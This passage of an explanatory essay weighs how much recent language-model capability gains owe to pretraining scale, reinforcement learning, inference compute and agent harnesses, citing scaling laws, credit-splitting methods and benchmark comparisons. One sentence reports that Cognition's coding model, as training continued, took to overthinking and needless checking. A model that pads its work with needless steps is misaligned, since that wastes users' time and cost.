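# Whether AI capability gains come from pretraining scale or from post-training and tools as well

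## The stages of building a model and what it means to credit one of them

A large language model is a program that predicts text one fragment at a time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these models in stages and then run them inside other software, which lets them search the web, edit files or execute code. These systems have improved quickly since 2024 on tests of mathematics, programming and office work. Over the same period, the developers trained larger models on better data, added far more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), let the models write at length before answering, and rebuilt the software around them. Researchers dispute how much of the improvement came from each change.

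The dispute affects forecasts. If most capability gains come from pretraining scale, whoever owns the most computing hardware will probably lead, and progress will slow when hardware budgets stop growing. If most of the gains came from a training stage that started small and grew fast, the outlook depends on how much further that stage can grow.

### From raw text to a base model

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage. The developer collects a very large body of text, code and other data, splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. The model consists of numbers called parameters, often many billions of them. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to give the token that actually came next a higher probability. The average error on these predictions is called the loss. The result of pretraining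 is a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but has had little training in following instructions or completing tasks.

Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Meta trained Llama 2 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens. By this formula, that took roughly 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

Much of the faith in size goes back to scaling laws, regularities that Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2020 and Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised in 2022. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from the 2022 version:

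$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*L* is the loss, and *E* is a floor that more parameters and more data cannot remove. The other two terms are the error from having too few parameters and too little data. Both shrink as *N* and *D* grow, but each further cut of the same size takes a larger increase in parameters or data than the last. The law let developers use small runs to estimate the loss of a very expensive one. It does not predict how a given drop in loss translates into the ability to fix a bug.

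### Mid-training and reinforcement learning

After pretraining, many developers continue next-token prediction for a while on a narrower mix of data, with more code, mathematics and text written as instructions and answers. This stage has recently become known as mid-training. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces the term, on hearsay, to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that it has no standard definition. Mid-training is usually understood to use less data than pretraining but more than the stages that follow.

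*RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis by Kourabi and Patel (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that developers use mid-training to make a model's knowledge more current and to prepare the model for reinforcement learning. It adds that some of the mid-training data consists of recorded attempts from the reinforcement learning of earlier models. Counting mid-training as pretraining therefore credits pretraining with material that reinforcement learning produced.

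Post-training is all the training after pretraining. Some of it is fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples. The part in dispute is reinforcement learning on tasks. The model repeatedly attempts tasks, a check determines whether each attempt succeeded, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters based on the result.

Software tasks show the loop well because programmers already write the checks. According to Kourabi and Patel, a task collection called SWE-rebench started from 450,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) in 30,000 public code repositories. A change qualified only if it came with tests, at least one test failed before the change, every failing test passed after it, and nothing that had worked before broke. That left 21,336 tasks. In training, the model gets the old code and a description of the problem, writes its own fix, and earns the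 reward if the tests pass. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

In GRPO, a common algorithm for the update step, the model makes a group of attempts at the same task. The algorithm then makes the tokens in better-than-average attempts more probable and those in worse attempts less probable. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, none is better than average, and the model learns nothing from the task. This kind of training therefore needs a starting model that already gets the task right occasionally, which the earlier stages must supply.

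### Inference compute and the harness

A finished model still uses computation each time it runs. This inference compute grows with the number of tokens the model writes. Until late 2024, most models answered more or less directly. Raschka (2025) recalls in *The State Of LLMs 2025* that scaling still worked then but had not much changed how models behaved in practice, except for OpenAI's newly released o1, which wrote out its reasoning before it answered. DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. These reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought, in which they break a problem into steps and go back over their own mistakes.

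The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, stresses that a developer pays for training once and can spread that cost over every customer, while the cost of inference recurs with every question. If a model needs ten or a hundred times as many tokens per answer, the inference cost of each answer rises by the same multiple.

The last piece is the harness, also called a scaffold. A model on its own only produces text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* defines the harness as the loop that calls the model, carries out its tool calls, and determines when to stop. If the model writes a command, the harness runs it and passes the output back to the model for the next round. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns in its engineering notes that a test of an "agent" measures the model and the harness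 together. Developers also use the harness in training. During reinforcement learning, they run many copies of it at once to generate the attempts from which the model learns.

### More compute, or better use of it

"Better pretraining" can mean two things that people often confuse. A developer can use more compute, or can find better data, a better architecture or a better training method, so that the same compute produces a better model. The 2022 scaling law is an example of the second. It led developers to rebalance model size against data, and Ho and colleagues calculate that this alone cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models of the time.

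Researchers compare gains from physical compute and better methods using effective compute, which doubles when a method reaches the same loss with half the FLOP. Ho and colleagues estimate from 231 models published between 2012 and 2023 that the compute needed for a fixed loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Over 2014 to 2023, that rate implies a 22,000-fold gain from better methods, compared with about a million-fold from physical compute. They are wary of the 22,000-fold figure because their data do not directly show a gain of that size. They also note that larger models and better methods tended to arrive together, which makes their effects hard to separate by regression, and that their estimate cannot separate the effect of better data from that of better use of the same data.

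Many methods improve efficiency more in larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its extrapolated efficiency gains (in logarithms) to just two such changes: the 2022 rebalancing and the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. If that is right, some of the progress that seems to come from a steady stream of new ideas comes from steadily growing training budgets.

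Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) made the most recent attempt to divide credit for the gains, in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, relating each one's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam of academic knowledge, to its training compute, release period and developer. They measured scores in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, and found that ten times the compute adds 0.79. The top score rose from 30.2% early in the period (Llama 2 70B) to 84.6% at the end (OpenAI's GPT-4.5), an increase of 2.5 in log-odds.

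By the paper's figures, GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2, or 3.7 tenfold increases. At 0.79 per tenfold increase, scale alone adds 2.9, which is more than the whole rise. Methods shared across the field add 0.7, and company know-how adds 0.3. A remainder of −1.3 brings the total back down, because GPT-4.5 performed less well for its compute, relative to OpenAI's other models, than Llama 2 did relative to Meta's.

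Some of those inputs are uncertain. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, so Mertens and colleagues rely on an outside estimate, although scale still dominates when they drop every model with an estimate from that source. The bigger limitation is that they left out reasoning models because they had no data on compute spent while answering. When they put the ten excluded models back in, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, though scale remained the largest factor. Their result is good evidence about how models got better at an exam before reasoning models became the norm, but much weaker evidence about agents that work through a task in many steps.

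### Two yardsticks

Individual tests wear out as models approach full marks, so comparisons over several years need something longer-lasting. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per model. It borrows a technique from school testing, where examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, which sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker from stronger models. The expected score is

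$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

so a model whose capability equals the difficulty should get half marks. Epoch AI fits all the values together and fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A single ECI value means nothing alone; only differences do. At the index's launch, as Epoch AI explains, a gain of 5 points matched about one doubling on the other yardstick.

That other yardstick is the 50% time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs models on the same tasks, and fits a curve of each model's success rate against human time. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. OpenAI's o3, for instance, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The horizon measures the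 difficulty of the tasks, though people often misread it as the length of time a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks faster than people do. A model's success rate also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR regards values above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

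Both measures apply to finished products. Epoch AI deliberately uses no information about compute or training when it fits the index, and METR picks a suitable harness for each model before running the tests. A rise in either measure therefore shows that the product as a whole improved, and dividing the gain among the stages requires other evidence.

### Why credit does not divide cleanly

Dividing credit among the stages would be awkward even with perfect data. Suppose a developer built four versions of a model and gave each the same test. The scores in this table are invented.

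| | Without reinforcement learning | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller base model | 20 | 40 |
| Larger base model | 30 | 70 |

Making the base model larger without changing anything else adds 10 points. Adding reinforcement learning to the smaller model adds 20. Doing both adds 50, which is 20 points more than the sum of the separate gains, so those 20 points come from combining the two changes.

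Whether scale or reinforcement learning appears to matter more depends on which the developer adds first. A developer who scales up first and then adds reinforcement learning will see 10 points from scale and 40 from reinforcement learning, and may well conclude that size hardly matters any more. In the other order, reinforcement learning brings 20 points and scale brings 30, so scale appears to matter more, even though the four models are the same in both cases.

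A standard solution is to average over the two orders, which gives scale (10 + 30) / 2 = 20 points and reinforcement learning (40 + 20) / 2 = 30. Game theorists call such an average the Shapley value, and Ho and colleagues used it to conclude that compute brought 60–95% of the gains in pretraining, and better methods 5–40%. The shares add up to the total only because the method splits the 20 shared points evenly, a convention that no measurement of the models could confirm or refute. If we instead count what the best model would lose without each ingredient, scale gets 30 points and reinforcement learning gets 40, which adds up to 70 points when the total gain was 50.

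The units also matter a little. If the scores are percentages and one measures gains in log-odds, as Mertens and colleagues do, two changes that simply added up would bring the fourth model to about 53 rather than 50, which shrinks the unexplained surplus from 20 points to 17.

A surplus of this kind could plausibly arise because reinforcement learning gets no signal from tasks on which every attempt fails. A stronger base model will occasionally succeed on more of the hard tasks, so the same training gets a signal from more of them. But if a larger model and a trained smaller one had learned to avoid the same mistakes, combining scale and training would bring less than the sum of their separate gains.

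Real comparisons usually include fewer scores than the table. A company might release the smaller plain model one year and the larger trained one the next, so outsiders see only the scores of 20 and 70. Any split of the 50-point gain between size and training fits those two scores. Adding the harness and inference compute makes four factors, so a full comparison needs sixteen versions of the model and an average over the twenty-four orders in which the factors can be added.

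### The main positions

Mertens and colleagues' results support the view that capability gains come from pretraining scale. They estimate that training compute explains 80–90% of the performance differences at the frontier, and pretraining took up nearly all of that compute in the models they studied.

Kourabi and Patel argue that reinforcement learning has driven the recent gains. Their main example is OpenAI, which they say kept the same base model for its flagship releases over about 18 months while performance kept rising. They grant that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained a good deal from larger pretraining runs. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who has since left, took a similar view of 2025. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, he says that models stayed about the same size while reinforcement learning runs got much longer. He describes the companies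 as using up an "overhang", which suggests a one-time catch-up.

Ord compares a reasoning model with its presumed base model and argues that most of the gain comes from inference compute.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) argue in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* that the stages work only in combination. In their experiments with very small models and artificial problems, reinforcement learning extended what a model could do only where pretraining had supplied the basic skills but left room to improve.

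These views conflict less than they seem to. Mertens and colleagues' data end in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models, which are Kourabi and Patel's main subject, so both could be right about the models they studied. Ord's disagreement with Kourabi and Patel is partly about classification, since he credits to use a gain that they credit to training. The gain depends on both, because a model needs reinforcement learning before it can make good use of a long chain of thought, and much of the benefit of that training disappears if the model has to answer briefly.

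## Released models compared with the base they were built on

If two released models share a base model, pretraining cannot explain why one scores higher than the other. Analysts look for such pairs because commercial products are usually the only full-sized models that outsiders can test before and after additional training. Good pairs are hard to find because companies rarely name the base model behind a product and usually change several things between releases.

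Analysts also use "base" loosely in these comparisons. The usual starting points, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were chat products that had already gone through post-training, so a comparison that starts from either one measures only what later post-training added.

### OpenAI, DeepSeek and Cursor

In the best-known claim of a fixed base, Kourabi and Patel say that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They give no source, and other analysts are less sure. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg call GPT-4o the likely predecessor of o1, but they think it very possible that OpenAI based o3 on GPT-4.1.

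The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* gives the claim some indirect support, because it implies that none of the earlier GPT-5 models had a completely new base. But that description is the outlet's own, not a quotation from OpenAI, and it doesn't specify which older base OpenAI used or whether OpenAI partly retrained it.

If GPT-5.5 has a fully new base and GPT-5.4 does not, we can compare a step with a new base to a step without one. On Terminal-Bench, a test of multi-step work on a computer's command line, OpenAI reported scores of 62.2% for GPT-5.2, 75.1% for GPT-5.4 and 82.7% for GPT-5.5. The score rose 12.9 points in the step on the older base and 7.6 points in the step to the new one. The first gain is also larger in log-odds (0.61 against 0.46), which allow for the shrinking room for improvement near 100%. So OpenAI could still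 make large gains without a fully new base. The step to the new base may still have brought more improvement per month, since GPT-5.5 followed GPT-5.4 more quickly than GPT-5.4 followed GPT-5.2.

Even the 12.9-point gain depends on who ran the test. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor and trains its own coding models, ran GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in its own harness for the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). It measured 60.5% and 66.5%, a gain of 6 points. Part of the shortfall came from OpenAI's safety filters, which blocked GPT-5.4 on five tasks that Cursor then counted as failures.

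DeepSeek's R1 is V3 with reasoning training added, but Ho and Berg explain that the gap between the two models doesn't capture the full benefit of that training. DeepSeek had built an early version of R1 on the older V2.5 and partly trained V3 on its outputs, a method called distillation. V3 therefore already had some of the benefit of reasoning training. R1's training also included fine-tuning on worked examples, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning alone. Ho and Berg had too few other DeepSeek models to fit a scaling curve and made no estimate for the pair.

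Cursor has said most clearly that it kept the base model fixed. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that Cursor built Composer 1.5 by scaling reinforcement learning 20 times further on the same pretrained model as Composer 1. Post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model. The scores below are from the *Composer 2 Technical Report*. CursorBench consists of tasks from Cursor engineers' own work, and SWE-bench Multilingual consists of reported software problems in several programming languages.

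| Model | How it was made | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | Cursor's first agentic coding model | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | Same pretrained model, 20 times the reinforcement learning | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Released by the Chinese developer Moonshot | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 with more pretraining on code, then reinforcement learning | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |

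Composer 1.5 gained between 6 and 9 points over Composer 1 on each test, and none of that can come from a larger pretraining run. But more than reinforcement learning changed between the versions. Cursor describes Composer 1.5 as a thinking (or reasoning) model and calls the thinking stages critical to its intelligence. The model also learned to summarise its own work when it ran out of room for more text, so it could continue long tasks. Cursor gives no token counts for the two versions, and the comparison can't separate the effect of training from the effect of working longer.

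Composer 2 moved to a new base, Kimi K2.5, and gained another 17 points on CursorBench. The new base alone can't account for that gain, because it scored below Composer 1.5 on all three tests. Cursor's additional training raised Kimi K2.5's CursorBench score by 25 points, compared with the 6 points Composer 1.5 gained over Composer 1. The larger gain doesn't show that reinforcement learning works better on a stronger base, because Composer 1 had already been through Cursor's reinforcement learning and Kimi K2.5 had not. Cursor's training of Kimi K2.5 also began with a round of further pretraining on code, so part of the 25-point gain came from mid-training.

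Composer 2 improved most over Kimi, its base model, on CursorBench, the test that most resembled its training. Cursor trained the model in copies of its own harness, on tasks chosen to match what its users ask for, and CursorBench uses the same harness and similar tasks. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored 8.6 points higher than Kimi when Cursor ran both models. Moonshot reports 73.0% for Kimi on that test, which would reduce the gain to 0.7 points.

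Composer 2.5, from May 2026, started from the same Kimi checkpoint as Composer 2. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that Cursor trained it on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, and that it scored 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual, 6 points more than its predecessor. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor followed its earlier recipe, including the extra pretraining on code. Cursor doesn't seem to think it can keep improving its models this way indefinitely, since it is now training a much larger one from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute, and expects a major leap in capability.

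### Reasoning training measured in pretraining compute

Ho and Berg estimated the size of the change from ordinary models to reasoning models by asking how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the training compute and test scores of OpenAI's GPT models, found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score, and divided it by the compute used for GPT-4o. The ratio is called the compute-equivalent gain.

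On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, reasoning training raised o1's score about as much as nine times the pretraining would have. Ho and Berg repeated the calculation on two mathematics tests, with other OpenAI reasoning models, and with Anthropic's Claude models. The estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of around 10. They think the reasoning models most likely took less than 20% more training compute than the models they came from, so reasoning training improved scores on these tests with much less compute than extra pretraining would have needed.

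The paper lists several reasons to doubt its estimate of the equivalent gain. The fitted curve ignores improvements in pretraining methods. Newer GPT models had better methods as well as more compute, so the curve overstates the effect of compute and understates the equivalent gain. The data were also sparse, and the model pairs involved guesswork.

The size of the gain also depends on the benchmark. Ho and Berg examined Epoch AI's collection of benchmarks and found that reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of them and more than 5 points on most of the others. Scores improved a great deal in mathematics but barely improved in writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken. Ho and Berg suspect training works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, and they point out that benchmarks contain an unusually large share of such tasks.

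A reasoning model's score reflects both its training and the extra text it writes when answering. To separate the two, Ho and Berg used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because users can switch its extended thinking on and off. They assumed that Anthropic had made it by adding reasoning training to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is plausible, because Anthropic describes 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off as an "upgraded version" of 3.5 Sonnet.

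With thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had about half of the gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and turning thinking on brought the other half. The two halves multiply, so if the whole gain was equivalent to ten times the compute, training and thinking each accounted for a factor of about three.

### Ord's calculation

Ord saw a problem with this split. Even with thinking switched off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes more than its predecessor, about twice as much by Ord's account and two to three times as much by Ho and Berg's. Some of the gain Ho and Berg credited to training could therefore come from writing more. They treated this as a source of uncertainty, while Ord included it in the calculation.

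He kept their data and their assumption about the two Claude models. For each of three tests he plotted the scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet against the number of tokens it had written, with tokens on a logarithmic scale. The points lay close to a straight line, so each doubling of the tokens added about the same number of points. The line can be written as

$$T(n) = a + b\log n$$

where *T*(*n*) is the score that the trained model would get with *n* tokens. Suppose the older model writes *n*₀ tokens and scores *s*₀, and the newer one writes *n*₁ at its highest setting. The total gain then splits into two parts:

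$$T(n_1)-s_0 = \underbrace{T(n_0)-s_0}_{\text{training}} + \underbrace{T(n_1)-T(n_0)}_{\text{inference}}$$

The training part is the distance from the older model's score up to the line, at the older model's token count. This is how much better the newer model would do if it wrote no more than the older one. The inference part is the further rise in score along the line as the newer model writes more.

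| Test | Gain from training (points) | Gain from inference (points) | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (high-school competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition problems) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The 28-point gain on MATH level 5 required chains of thought up to 30 times as long, which made each answer up to 30 times as expensive. Accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of length, so every further gain of the same size would multiply the cost again.

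Ord discusses two weaknesses in the calculation. First, a straight line can't continue indefinitely on a test that ends at 100%, which matters most for OTIS Mock AIME, where the scores cover much of the range. He reports that the training part stays substantially smaller with any S-shaped curve he might use instead. Second, the calculation assumes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the base. If Anthropic had also improved the base model, some of the points he credits to reinforcement learning would have come from that improvement, and reinforcement learning's share would be even smaller.

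### Why the two estimates differ

Ho and Berg's half and Ord's 82% differ less than they appear to. On MATH level 5, Ord's line rises 28 points over a 30-fold increase in tokens, or about 5.7 points per doubling. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off writes two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor and falls on that line, the extra tokens add 6 to 9 points. With Ord's 6 points from training, the total gain with thinking off is 12 to 15 points, or 34–44% of the full gain. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether to count those 6 to 9 points as training or inference. The rest probably comes from the units, since Ho and Berg measured equivalent compute and Ord measured percentage points.

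A more basic difficulty with the 82% is that it depends on the order of the two changes. Ord adds training first, at a fixed number of tokens, and then adds the tokens. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had instead written 30 times as much before any reasoning training, it might have gained very little. If it gained nothing, longer answers would add 0 points in this order and training would add all 34. Averaging the two orders, as the Shapley value does, would then give 14 points to inference and 20 to training, lowering the inference share from 82% to 41%.

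A gain of exactly zero is the extreme case, because an ordinary model can benefit from more computation in other ways, such as answering the same question many times and choosing the most common answer. That would push the average back towards inference, but we don't know how far because nobody ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet that way for this comparison.

Ord accepts that the model needs the training to make good use of longer chains, so his account is compatible with either order. His figures are useful for estimating how much of the improvement a customer would lose by paying for no more tokens than the older model used. On MATH level 5, the loss would be 28 of the 34 points. The figures don't show that Anthropic could have gained those 28 points without the training.

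### Longer tasks and human costs

Ryan Greenblatt raised a different objection in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. He accepts that models use far more computation per task than they used to, but says they may be using more on the same kind of task or doing larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them. In his view, only an increase in cost relative to the human cost should count as inference scaling.

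An example with invented prices shows the difference. Suppose a person earns $100 an hour. Last year's model could do one-hour tasks for $5, and this year's model can do eight-hour tasks for $40. The cost per task has risen eightfold but is still 5% of what the person would charge, so the developer could make the same kind of improvement again and the model would remain just as cheap relative to a person. If the new model instead needs $700 to do the eight-hour task, it costs 88% as much as the person, and the developer has little room to make another improvement this way before hiring a person becomes cheaper.

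Greenblatt describes this with a curve of task length against budget. At first, a model's cost grows in proportion to task length, as a person's does. Beyond some length, additional spending brings diminishing returns. He expects a more capable model mainly to extend the range over which cost stays proportional to length. He suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, with some exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably depended on spending much more relative to human cost. His charts use made-up data, so his view of 2025 is an informed guess. A reader of the post suggested testing it by checking whether inference costs have been doubling faster than time horizons.

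The objection doesn't affect Ord's figures for the two Claude models, because both answered the same questions on his three tests. The time a person would need was therefore the same, and token use rose 30-fold relative to that time too. But the objection does affect what we can infer about agents, since a coding agent that uses ten times as many tokens on a job that would take an engineer ten times as long isn't evidence that progress is becoming unaffordable.

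### The price of a fixed level of capability

Higher inference costs may also be temporary. Epoch AI replies to Ord in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the price of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year after a model first reaches it. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after.

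*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds the same range for tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering, but it draws partly on Epoch AI's data, so it is not fully independent confirmation. It also attributes the fall to economic forces and better hardware as well as better algorithms, so only part of the fall should count as progress in the models.

If the cost of an answer falls 5- to 10-fold a year, a 30-fold increase would disappear in about a year and a half to just over two years. By then the best models would be doing harder tasks, and customers who want them would still pay a high price. Epoch AI concedes that the costs can be significant in the short run. It also warns that the decline could slow, because very small models may be unable to work as general agents however well a developer trains them. The measured decline may overstate the real one, since cheap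 models that learned from larger ones often do better on benchmarks than in other use.

Part of the fall in price comes from training models on reasoning that earlier models produced. Once a large model has written good chains of thought, a developer can train a smaller model to imitate them, or train the next model to reason more briefly. Anthropic substantially shortened Claude's reasoning between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. This complicates any permanent division of gains between training and inference. If a model needs 10,000 tokens to solve a problem and its successor learns from those solutions to solve it with 1,000, Ord's method would attribute the first model's success mostly to inference and the second model's mostly to training.

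Epoch AI agrees with Ord that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make use of longer outputs, and that for problems a model can already solve with enough effort, more inference is often a better use of resources than more training. But it adds that reinforcement learning also makes some tasks possible, including many of METR's, that the earlier model could not have done with any amount of inference. Measuring how quickly the earlier model's score rises with tokens would not reveal such a gain. Epoch AI also doubts Ord's later estimate that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times more compute to match 100 times more inference, because the published data behind it are limited.

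### Later generations

The two Claude models show what happened when developers first added reasoning. By late 2025 every new flagship already had it, and the more useful question was how one reasoning model differed from the next, which Ord called the more important piece of further work. He expected more reinforcement learning to move the line of scores up or to the left, usually without changing its slope, and to let the model use longer chains. This was hard to test with the available data because any improvement to the base model or the training data between two releases would look like a benefit of reinforcement learning.

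The nearest thing to such a comparison is an example in Epoch AI's reply. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. The cost fell only to about a third, because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive.

GPT-5.2 did as well as the earlier model with an eighth of the tokens, which in Ord's terms means the whole line had moved to the left. Longer thinking therefore can't explain the improvement. The comparison doesn't show what caused it, but GPT-5.2 cost more per token, which suggests that it may have been larger, and OpenAI had also had eight months to improve its training.

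GPT-5.5 followed a similar pattern with a new base. The Next Web reports that, according to OpenAI, the model beat GPT-5.4 on a range of agentic tests while using fewer tokens. In a briefing covered by Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026), OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman called it a "faster, sharper thinker for fewer tokens". Both claims come from OpenAI itself, and the price per token rose again. If they are accurate, the gains came from some mixture of the new base and its post-training, not from using more tokens.

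Not every developer has moved towards shorter answers. Cognition, which makes coding agents, reports in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* that its model learned to reason more and take more turns on difficult problems as reinforcement learning continued. Scores kept improving, but staff who used the model noticed overthinking and needless checking. The inference share that Ord found in 2025 therefore looks specific to one transition. It could be much lower for a developer that trains for brevity and just as high for one that doesn't.

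### Thousands of open models

Pairs of commercial models are few and uncertain, but thousands of models with published weights have a known base. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses these models to study how well a model can do after post-training, given the compute used to pretrain its base. It combines about 5,000 existing evaluations with more than 2,000 new ones, on six tests.

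Average scores would mostly reflect how many careless fine-tunes people had uploaded. Zhang, Jin and colleagues therefore estimated the 98th percentile, the score that only the best 2% of post-trained models exceed at each level of pretraining compute. They call this the capability boundary and fit it with an S-shaped curve:

$$q(z) = y_0 + \frac{L}{1+e^{-(a+\beta z)}}$$

Here *z* is the logarithm of pretraining compute, *y*₀ is the floor and *L* is the height of the rise. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the fitted boundary is 83% on IFEval (an instruction-following test), 56% on MMLU-Pro and 54% on MATH level 5.

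They then compared this boundary with the scores of base models without post-training. On the knowledge exam MMLU-Pro, the base models were already close to the boundary, but on MATH level 5 and IFEval they were far below it. Post-training can thus greatly change how a model reasons and follows instructions while adding little to what it knows. Mertens and colleagues measured progress on MMLU-Pro, where post-training adds little, which helps to explain why they found such a large role for compute.

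The comparison is somewhat biased towards post-training. Each base model has one official version, but thousands of people have fine-tuned the popular ones, and the best of their attempts set the boundary. Some of the gap therefore comes from the number of attempts.

The boundary also moved faster on some tests than on others. Zhang, Jin and colleagues fitted it to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. It held to within about 2% on four of the six tests, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA, so a few months of new post-training methods hardly changed the scores that models could reach on those tests with a given amount of pretraining. On MATH level 5, newer models kept exceeding the boundary.

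In a second calculation, the estimated boundary for a small model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end on MATH level 5, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Post-training should not get all the credit for this gain, because the calculation holds the number of parameters fixed but not the compute. A developer can pretrain a model of this size on many more tokens than before. It can also train the model on solutions written by a much larger one, in which case the small model's score partly reflects the larger model's pretraining.

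Model size continued to matter as post-training improved. The estimated effect of parameter count on the MATH level 5 boundary, measured in log-odds, tripled over the period. When Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested newer models, the boundary on that test had risen mainly among those with the most pretraining compute, with little sign of a general rise among those with less. One would expect the opposite if post-training were replacing scale. The pattern fits better with the idea that a stronger base gains more from the same post-training, though the data can't rule out that developers with large budgets did better post-training.

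## Training experiments that vary one stage at a time

Outsiders who compare released products have to guess what the developer changed between versions. Researchers who train their own models can change one stage and hold the rest fixed, although they can afford to do this only with models far smaller than the commercial ones. They use these experiments to study whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably, and how much pretraining affects what reinforcement learning can then achieve.

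### Counting repeated attempts

One way to find out whether a model could already solve a problem is to let it try many times. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

and a model's pass@*k* on a whole test is the average over the problems. With a 5% chance per attempt, pass@1 is 5% and pass@64 is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. If training raises the chance per attempt to 60%, pass@1 rises by 55 points and pass@64 by less than 4. The model now usually solves a problem that it used to solve occasionally.

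Training can also raise pass@1 while lowering pass@64. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems on a single attempt. If training raises that chance to 60% on 90 of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other ten, pass@1 rises from 5% to 54%, but pass@64 falls from 96% to 90%. This could easily happen, because reinforcement learning makes the approaches that earned rewards more probable and others less probable. The model might stop trying an unusual approach that was the only one that worked on those ten problems.

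### Base models that catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared open base models with versions of the same models trained by reinforcement learning. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B, along with versions that other researchers had trained to get the right final answer. They tested both versions of each model on six sets of problems, from school arithmetic to the AIME, a hard American competition.

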